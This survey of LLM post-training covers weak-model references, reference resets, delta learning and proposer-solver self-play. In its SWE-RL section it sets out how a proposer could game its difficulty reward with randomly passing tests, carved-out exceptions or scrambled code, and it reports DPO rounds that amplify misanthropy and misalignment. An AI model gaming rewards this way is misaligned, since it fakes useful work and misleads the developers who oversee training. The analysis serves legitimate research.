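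A policy can learn more from a weaker model's rollouts than from its own when a stronger model grades every token. In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B entirely on rollouts from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher. The average maths score was 56.3, compared with 48.3 when the policy learned from its own rollouts. The same change raised the code score from 27.2 to 31.1 and the science score from 37.2 to 41.5.

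If the policy's probabilities are closer to the small model's than the teacher's are, the small model's typical tokens get a negative advantage on average, and training makes the policy less likely to produce them. But training still raises the probability of any token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the policy does, so it does not reject the whole text.

The gains were much smaller when the models reasoned at length before answering, at 2.0 points overall for the 1.7B policy and 1.1 for a 4B one. Hwang and colleagues also tried degrading the policy's own rollouts, which helped less than using a separate weak model. An old checkpoint could also supply weak rollouts, but grading their tokens would still require a stronger teacher.

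## Weaker models as reference policies

An old checkpoint can also shape training as a reference policy, without playing a game or writing an answer. RLHF and DPO both compare the policy's probabilities with those of a reference policy that the developer chooses. This choice affects the size of each update and, in some methods, its direction.

### What the reference does to an update

In RLHF, the policy trains as if the reward for an answer y were:

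r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second term is the penalty, and β sets its strength. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end. As the reward signal fades, this penalty increasingly pulls the policy back towards the reference.

DPO's implicit reward is β times the same log ratio. The choice of reference therefore changes a pair's margin and weight, but not the direction of its update, s(w) − s(l).

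*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that PPO traditionally measured change from the previous version of the policy, whereas alignment training almost always measures it from the initial fine-tuned model. A developer could also use a reference weaker than the initial model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of a chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, by 20. Suppose also that this relative log-probability is 20 lower under a weaker model than under the initial one.

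| Reference | Pull of the RLHF penalty | DPO margin | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | Back to the start of training | 2 | 0.12 |
| Fresh copy of the current policy | None at first | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weaker model | Back past the start of training | 4 | 0.02 |

In these two formulas, a weaker reference makes a fading signal worse. The exception in DPO is a pair on which the policy favors the preferred response less strongly than the weak model does. For example, a margin of −2 gives a weight of 0.88. Weak models become more useful when a method rewards the difference between two models instead of penalizing it.

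### Resetting the reference in long runs

A fixed reference limits how far training can go. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward for a correct answer and β are both 1. The best policy for that objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, raising the success rate to 23%. If the developer then makes the trained policy the new reference and trains again, the odds rise by the same factor. After five rounds, the success rate is 94%.

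Dividing β by five would give the same optimum without any resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such a schedule, keeping the initial reference and dividing β by the round number. This worked better than a constant β but worse than resets. The paper attributes the gap to resets keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty lets it move away.

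Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the path that training takes can matter a great deal. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best answer. In the task they construct, the base model needs at most six. Ordinary policy-gradient training then raises the expected reward at every step, but for a long time it does this by favouring good answers over the best one. During training, the number of samples needed grows to about exp(c/√ε), where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept and c is a constant. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly squares that number. The gradient nearly vanishes, and training time grows at least in proportion to the number of samples. This is an extreme version of the mediocre plateau that Shang and colleagues describe.

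Penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse. To let the policy get within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty's weight β must be of order ε, and a penalty that weak has a substantial effect only after the best answer has become extremely rare. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that the usual penalty discourages a policy from writing what the reference rarely writes, but not from dropping answers that the reference often gives.

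Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, which keeps the policy close to a model that still has good coverage. For policies with fixed internal features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and steps needed by versions of PPO and GRPO with resets depends on the base model's coverage. The collapse is a worst case built for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real runs collapse.

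The best-known practical use is prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, training on checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty comes to dominate. ProRL periodically copies a recent policy into the reference and clears the optimizer's stored averages. The survey gives the penalty's contribution to the coefficient on each token:

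β × (π_ref(token)/π(token) − 1)

NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same kind of reset, sets β to 0.0001. At that setting, a token that the policy has made more common loses at most 0.0001, which is negligible beside an advantage of around 1. But a token that the policy has made a thousand times rarer gains about 0.1 when it appears. Right after a reset, the contribution is zero for every token.

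NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic and instruction following. Validation scores fell near the end of the first run. For the second run, the team reset the reference policy and the optimizer but kept the other settings, and scores improved again. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for unfinished answers or twice as many rollouts per prompt. By the end, accuracy had risen by 14.7 points on maths, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but these gains came from the whole training recipe, not the resets alone. The second run is the clearest evidence for resetting the reference policy, though resetting the optimizer may also have helped.

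Resetting the reference also returns the measured distance from it to zero, so the penalty no longer limits the policy's total drift from the base model. Verma describes over-optimized runs of this kind, in which held-out scores typically fall between steps 100 and 300. If the reference is meant to protect the base model's abilities, he advises keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

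### Mixing a weak model into the prediction

Supervised fine-tuning has no silent groups, but its signal fades too. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 99.8%, the gradient on that token's logit is only 0.002. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, reopen this gradient by mixing in the predictions of an earlier checkpoint. Their method, WMSS, works as follows:

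1. Fine-tune a base model to get the strong model, and keep the base model as the weak one.
2. Measure both models' entropy, or uncertainty, on every training example.
3. Sample examples with a preference for high scores, and drop duplicates.
4. For each token, average the two models' logits and train both models so that the averaged prediction favours the correct token.
5. Keep only the strong model.

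The selection rule has one term for examples on which the model has become more certain since the weak checkpoint and another for those on which it has become less certain. By default both have a weight of 0.1, so the score simplifies to:

0.8 × H_strong + 0.1 × |H_strong − H_weak|

H is entropy. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 0.44, and the change in entropy contributes only 0.04 of that. Selection therefore depends mostly on how uncertain the model is now, and a rise in entropy counts the same as an equal fall.

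A small example shows what the mixing does. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the strong model has logits of 8 for the correct one and 1 for each of two wrong ones, A and B. The weak model has logits of 3, 3 and −1, so it confuses the correct token with A. The averages are 5.5, 2 and 0. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the following:

| | Correct token | Wrong token A | Wrong token B |
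|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's probability | 99.8% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Weak model's probability | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| Mixed probability | 96.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Push on the strong logit, ordinary training | +0.0018 | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| Push on the strong logit, mixed training | +0.0166 | −0.0146 | −0.0020 |

The pushes in the last row are already halved, because the strong model makes up half of the mixture. The push on the correct token is still nine times as large as before, and the push against A is sixteen times as large.

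The gradient would grow even if the weak model had learned nothing. If its three logits were equal, the push on the correct token would be larger still, at +0.0285, but A and B would be pushed down equally, at −0.0142 each. Flattening the prediction in any way restores the size of the update. The weak model's particular mistakes matter because they concentrate the update on the wrong tokens to which it assigns high probability.

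WMSS did better than ordinary fine-tuning for the same two epochs on all four base models:

| Base model | Maths, ordinary | Maths, WMSS | Code, ordinary | Code, WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.2 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-PT | 49.7 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.9 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

These are single runs, but the gains are consistent. UNDIAL, a rival method that lowers the correct token's logit without using a weak model, changed the three Qwen models' maths averages by −0.2, −2.9 and +0.7 points, in the order of the table. This suggests that the weak model's mistakes do more than soften the prediction. On three maths tests, selection alone raised the 4B Qwen model's average from 54.4 to 56.3, mixing alone to 58.2, and the two together to 59.9.

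The weak model trains along with the strong one. Freezing it lowered the final MATH-500 score from 68.8% to 63.2% in a test without example selection. This may be because a strong model paired with a frozen one learns to cancel the frozen model's errors, and these corrections distort its answers when it is used alone. The training signal still fades again when the mixed prediction becomes confident, and using a weak checkpoint too close to the strong model made performance worse.

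### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Preference training can use weak models without any change to the loss. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on a pair of poor answers can improve a model that already writes better ones, if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some useful way. Supervised training copies the chosen answer along with its faults. In DPO, the contributions of faults that both answers share largely cancel in s(w) − s(l), leaving the direction from the worse answer to the better one.

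The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO moved the count in the preferred direction, but past the number in the preferred responses.

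At a larger scale, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, always preferring a small model's answer to that of an even smaller model from the same family. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Score of the model writing the chosen answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
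| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

The Qwen models were not weaker than the student at everything, as the 3B model scored 63.1% on MATH, twice the student's 31.2%. The Llama pair is the fairer test in maths because the 3B Llama scored 75.7% on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0%. Using the Llama pair still raised the student's accuracy to 81.5%.

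A bigger quality gap helped only up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Training the student to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both answers in such a pair were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the perfect classifier. The useful part of the signal is:

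(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²)

The training signal depends on the gap in quality between the teachers, not on how good either one is, and it shrinks as the student improves. The factor that reflects the student's error rate is 0.75 at a 33% error rate and 0.02 at 4.5%. The proof also requires the teachers' errors to be mostly unrelated to the student's. This is plausible for random classifiers with many parameters, but less so for old checkpoints of the student, which are likely to share its mistakes. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, its average score rose by only 0.4 points.

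### Extracting a signal from a broken teacher

The gap between two models can also supply a reward for each token. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, do this in two stages. The first takes one fixed batch, with 16 rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts, and trains a copy of the policy on it for dozens of steps with little restraint. The copy extracts more from the batch than the usual few steps would, but drifts far from the policy. In the second stage, the original policy trains briefly on the same rollouts, with limits on how far it can move. The advantage of each token, before rescaling, is:

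log π_teacher(token) − log π_ref(token)

The teacher is the over-trained copy, and the reference is normally the policy from before the first stage. Because both are fixed, the signal does not fade as the student approaches the teacher. In one experiment, a teacher with 61.0% accuracy produced a student with 65.1%. When the formula used the changing student as the reference instead, the student reached only 61.2%.

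A teacher can be useful even when training has badly damaged its accuracy. Chen, Wang and Yan trained the copy to give every token in a correct rollout a probability of 1 and every token in a wrong rollout a probability of 0. Its accuracy collapsed and then partly recovered, and they used a checkpoint from the collapse as the reference. The signal for each token depends only on how much its probability changed between that checkpoint and the final teacher. If a token has a probability of 0.005 at the checkpoint and 0.02 in the final teacher, its signal is log 4, or about 1.39, even if the student already gives it 0.6.

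| Average over five maths competitions | Qwen3-4B | Nanbeige4-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Best over-trained teacher | 72.9 | 76.7 |
| Its student | 73.3 | 77.7 |
| Ruined teacher | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Its student | 71.1 | 74.9 |

Three rounds with ruined teachers also raised Qwen3.5-27B from 86.5 to 90.9 on four maths tests. However, a poorly chosen reference can lower accuracy. With the same ruined teacher, a reference from step 10 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one competition from 56.0% to 60.1%, while a reference from step 30 lowered it to 53.1%.

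An earlier checkpoint of the student can also serve as the reference. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B averaged 76.4 on three competitions, and the usual method no longer improved it with a new teacher that scored 77.5. Replacing the reference with the student from the first round, which had scored 71.1, raised the average to 79.3. The model's distance from the base model grew by two thirds, and its answers became much longer. Chen, Wang and Yan suspect that the signal pushed the model away from the old student's shorter answers as well as its weaker reasoning.

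### Traits that grow over repeated rounds

Longer answers may be harmless or even useful, but comparisons with an old model can also reinforce unwanted traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. Supervised training was mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it had no further effect. The traits faded or stayed level, and when models learned from documents written by their predecessors, only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait.

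DPO was the exception. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them, and training continued from the latest model. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew over the cycles under a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment grew very little. Another model's ratings of coherence mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The DPO experiments did not include sycophancy, but Roe and colleagues name it as a likely candidate for similar growth because users may keep preferring agreeable answers.

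Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, so a large gap to the initial model was not necessary. A persistent difference between chosen and rejected answers keeps changing the model, even in an unwanted direction, and each cycle adds to the last, just as resets multiplied the odds of a correct answer in the earlier example. T-SPIN's unchecked preference for newer answers carries the same risk.

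The growth nearly vanished when every cycle restarted from the initial model. It appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped after the second cycle. In both set-ups, DPO used the model from the start of each cycle as its reference, so restarting also kept the reference fixed. Continuing from the latest model while keeping the initial model as the reference would show how much of the growth depends on updating the reference.

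The experiments were small, with at most a few hundred pairs per cycle and 12 test questions per trait. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another and tracking undesirable traits that human raters tend to like. However, restarting also discards the improvements that developers wanted, except for those the model can relearn from the new preference pairs.

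## Self-play in which the model writes its own tasks

In self-play with a proposer and a solver, the model writes new tasks itself once it has mastered most of its existing ones. Old checkpoints and weaker models can help it learn more from existing tasks, but they can't add new ones. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, rewarding the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

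When the solver masters a kind of task, the proposer is no longer rewarded for proposing it, so training should push the proposer towards harder tasks. There is no hardest program or maths problem, so in principle the loop could produce useful tasks forever, but many such loops have stopped improving after a short time, and some have got worse.

### Two rewards for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in both roles without any problems written by people. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a short Python program with an input. The Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. The interpreter also checks the solver's answer. If s is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the proposer's reward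 is:

- 0 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The reward is highest for tasks with the lowest success rate above zero. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the training tasks were about code. Larger models gained more. A 3B model improved by 5.7 points and a 14B model by 13.2.

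Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, apply the idea to maths questions, for which no interpreter supplies the answer. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is:

1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

The reward for a question peaks at 1 when half of the solver's answers agree and falls to 0.2 when 90% do. The procedure then subtracts a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch. The solver trains only on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

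Reward variance is highest at the peak, so these questions give the solver large updates. But p̂ measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose five of the ten answers are the same wrong number, three are right, and the other two are different wrong numbers. The question earns the proposer the full reward, passes the filter, and trains the solver to repeat its mistake. A badly worded question that splits the answers evenly between two readings also earns the full reward.

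*R-Zero* raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three iterations. According to the *R-Zero* project page, 5.5 of those 6.5 points came in the first iteration.

Other papers try to improve the reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether a question would teach the solver to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree, instead of relying on one solver's uncertainty.

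### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

A success rate shows how hard a task is for the solver, but not whether the solver can learn from it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that a capable enough proposer could exploit this difference. In their system, one 32-billion-parameter model plants bugs in real software repositories and repairs them:

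1. As proposer, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, and removes or reverts code so that some tests fail.
2. It then deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code, that the bug breaks some of them, and that every changed code file contributes to the bug.
4. As solver, the model gets the broken code and the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass.
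5. Some failed repairs become the starting point for new bugs.

The proposer's reward adapts the one from Absolute Zero. With s as the share of successful repairs and α set to 0.8, it is:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α) × s otherwise

A single success in eight attempts earns the most. But aiming for a true success rate of one in eight would be a mistake, because all eight attempts would then fail 34% of the time and the proposer would pay the penalty. If the true rate is p, the average reward for a valid bug is:

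1 − (1 + α) × p − (1 + α) × (1 − p)⁸

Wei and colleagues put the peak at a success rate of around 20%. Solving the formula exactly gives (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, or a success rate of about 26%, for any value of α. Absolute Zero's reward has the same peak with eight attempts. With 64 attempts the peak moves to about 6%, so the difficulty that earns the proposer the most reward depends partly on how many attempts the developer has the compute to run.

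The proposer is therefore rewarded most for tasks that the solver completes about a quarter of the time, and it can produce them without posing a real problem. If it writes the tests, it can write one that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver submits. The solver's rewards then vary, but their expected update is zero.

Simple rules against this are easy to evade. If a test has to give the same verdict on the same code every time, the proposer can compute the verdict from the text of the code, so eight different repairs will still get effectively random verdicts. If the original code has to pass, the proposer can write an exception for it into the test. If the proposer can't change the tests at all, it can put the random failure into the program and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it, in which case the solver's best response is to leave the code unchanged.

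A more limited proposer could settle on one narrow skill and adjust the difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of multiplying ever longer numbers. The proposer could also chain tasks together and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a six-step chain 26% of the time. Once it reaches 90% per step, a 13-step chain brings the rate back to 25%. The solver becomes more reliable at that skill, but the tasks never require another one.

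This differs from games such as Go, in which a stronger opponent forces the player to improve at the game itself. Here, a proposer that fully optimizes its reward may be worse for the solver than one that has barely trained. Wei and colleagues therefore advise keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and basing its tasks on large amounts of varied real code.

The paper presents these strategies as theoretical possibilities, not observed behaviour. Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that came from people.

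The difficulty reward may have contributed little to these gains. A simpler reward, given for any bug that passed the checks, worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that one noisy success rate per bug gives the proposer too little information about what made the bug hard. Training only on stored bugs from earlier self-play did worse than the full loop, so having an improving model write new bugs helped even without a precise difficulty target. R-Zero's results are more favourable to training the proposer. In the first iteration, a trained proposer raised the solver's maths average by 3.7 points more than an untrained one for the 4B model and 1.5 points more for the 8B model. However, the trained proposer's reward also discouraged repetition, which may explain part of the difference.

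### Varied wording that hides repeated skills

Huang and colleagues found that the gains from their R-Zero method do not last. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one iteration and the 4-billion-parameter model after three, and larger models generally peaked later.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed the decline further. Between the third and fifth iterations, the 4B model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost to its level before training. The 8B model's average fell from 54.7 to 53.1, still above its 49.2 before training.

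They trace the decline to two gaps in R-Zero's repetition penalty. It compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier iterations without penalty. It also measures shared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if the same equations solve both. The penalty kept falling during training, even though the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

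The alternative, R-Diverse, has another model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variable names in place of story details such as chickens and cars. It converts the program into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all earlier questions. The proposer loses reward if the new question is too close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier iterations, to limit forgetting.

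With these changes, the 4B model's maths average rose from 50.7 after three iterations to 52.6 after five, and the 8B model's from 55.4 to 56.5. Removing the memory of earlier questions lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

The loop was still far from open-ended. Even under R-Diverse, GPT-4o judged more than half of the new questions equivalent to earlier ones. Li and colleagues also tested the solvers on 200 questions from each iteration, with answers from GPT-4o:

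| Questions from | Model before training | Solver those questions targeted | Solver after five iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Iteration 3 | 46.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Iteration 5 | 39.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

The difficulty reward worked throughout, keeping the proposer's questions near the intended 50%. But the untrained model could already solve 39% of the final questions, which suggests that the questions had not become much harder during training. The experiments support repetition as a cause of R-Zero's decline, but they don't separate its effect from that of training the solver on its own wrong majority answers.

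### Controlling which tasks enter training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that researchers have focused too much on the reward. They separate the reward from the "data gate", a rule that decides which proposed tasks enter the training pool. Absolute Zero already had a data gate, which admitted only programs that ran without errors, avoided certain packages and gave the same output when run twice.

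To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output. The gate accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward was either grounded, comparing its answer with the real output, or based on agreement, using the share of its 16 answers that matched. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

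They repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language whose programs always produce a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Artificial language, gate on | Artificial language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
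| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Claimed output | Real output | not tested | 0.6% | not tested | 58% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language. Every reward combination improved with the gate on, even when neither role's reward used the real output, but all of them failed on Python with the gate off.

The failures had different causes. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, the easiest way to earn more was to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. All 16 rollouts then earned a reward of 1, so the groups provided no training signal. Grounded rewards failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, number formatting or side effects. No solver could predict those outputs,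 so the rewards contained almost no information.

In the artificial language, outputs are never ambiguous, and solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. A reward can therefore be enough to prevent collapse if the environment already excludes ambiguous tasks. The claim that no reward suffices is also based on only a few rewards. The proposer's reward here is highest for programs that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero's is zero for them. Unpredictable programs therefore earned especially high rewards here, although a proposer could also exploit Absolute Zero's reward with a test that passes at random.

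Pu and colleagues call one of their results the grounded proposer paradox. Without the gate, and with the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer used the real output than when it relied on its own claims. One would expect the opposite, since the real output should keep the loop closer to the truth. Pu and colleagues attribute the faster collapse to the grounded proposer writing clearer programs, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. Agreement earned the same reward whether the answer was right or wrong, so clearer tasks led the solver to a false consensus more quickly. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 67%.

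The paradox concerns how fast the two runs collapsed on Python, since both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer finished ahead, at 38% compared with 18%, so the effect may depend on the kind of task.

The gate also has to be strict. Using agreement and claimed outputs, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the invalid programs through:

| Share of invalid programs admitted | Accuracy on predicting outputs |
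|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5%, test accuracy barely moved, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, an average that included other kinds of test hid the collapse because it was still slightly above its starting value. Letting in 5% only after 150 clean steps also did harm. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate.

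In Rad and colleagues' theory, a model can learn from a noisy verifier if the verifier's verdicts are better than chance. This condition would not predict the collapse seen here, because the theory assumes a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, invalid tasks also change what the proposer writes next, which can amplify the damage.

A strict gate prevented collapse but did not sustain the training signal. With grounded rewards and the gate on, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Under the strict gate, fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because there were too few new tasks of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

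### A guide that scores relevance and simplicity

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, try to keep the proposer useful over a much longer run. They work in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their starting point is a set of 3,323 theorems, mostly translated automatically from existing maths problems, and the aim is to prove as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B act as solver, proposer and guide. Each round works as follows:

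1. For every theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The solver attempts all the original and new theorems eight times each, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the original, the complexity of its conclusion and any redundant assumptions.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the solver and the proposer. The guide stays fixed.

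The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by 1 minus the solver's success rate. It earns nothing for a theorem that the solver never proves or that falls among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is:

relevance (0 to 5) + 2 − complexity (0 to 4) + 1 − redundancy (0 or 1)

The score can't go below zero, and a theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 automatically gets zero.

Self-play passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and a curve fitted to its results levels off 7% above that ceiling. Ordinary training failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in about four million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of these after eight million attempts, including attempts at the new theorems.

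After 200 rounds, the 7B model had also proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family did with four attempts at each. But the 7B model had attempted each theorem about 1,600 times while training on its successes, and a theorem counted as solved if any attempt had ever worked, so this does not make it the better prover.

Removing the guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%. Such estimates vary by about 1.1 points, but the version with the guide was ahead at every point in the run. Without the guide, the proposer gave the solver many more provable theorems, but they helped less. They were moderately hard because they were convoluted. More than 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

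Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem made a larger difference. With neither theorems nor a guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but with theorems and no guide it did clearly better. When the proposer saw the theorems but was never trained, self-play's results fell in between, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

These results show the limits of a gate that excludes invalid tasks. Lean never accepts a wrong proof, so the ambiguous answers that ruined the Python runs could not produce false rewards here, but the proposer still drifted towards useless theorems. Excluding invalid tasks keeps the rewards accurate, and the target theorems and the guide help make the tasks worth solving. Pu and colleagues regard the guide and their gate as compatible for a similar reason.

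*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines when this kind of loop can keep expanding. Chen and Li model theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. If the network is well connected and the proposer moves through it by a suitable random walk, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. To counter the drift towards artificial complexity, they propose choosing theorems that increase a measure of diversity across the network.

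### When the solver loses its variety

The solver's training method can also cut off the proposer's signal. Bailey and colleagues compared CISPO with REINFORCE½. CISPO, like GRPO, scores each proof against the average for its group. REINFORCE½ trains only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves in at most half of its attempts.

Under CISPO, the solver's entropy fell rapidly and its output became almost deterministic, so it tended to prove a given theorem either every time or never. Because the proposer gets no reward in either case, it stopped learning, and self-play had essentially the same estimated ceiling as CISPO alone.

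With REINFORCE½, entropy stayed stable during self-play and success rates remained spread out. Without self-play, it lost entropy, though more slowly than CISPO. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the supply of new theorems helped keep the solver's output varied, which made it easier for the proposer to learn. They don't rule out CISPO, but they expect it to need an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. REINFORCE½ and CISPO differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature preserved the variety.

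### What human data and documents add

The target theorems guide the Lean loop from outside. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) introduces R-Few, which uses human-labelled examples instead. The proposer is given between zero and five of them before it writes a question. The solver trains on both the examples and the new questions, limited to those of medium difficulty. The examples come from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

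Yu and colleagues compare R-Few with SPICE using average scores over nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks. In SPICE, the proposer writes questions about documents and takes the correct answers from the text. The proposer's reward peaks at a success rate of 50%.

| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
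| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, no self-play | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The anchored loops did better than the unanchored ones at both sizes. The differences among the anchored loops are less certain, partly because the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from an earlier report instead of the same set of runs. R-Few plateaued later than R-Zero.

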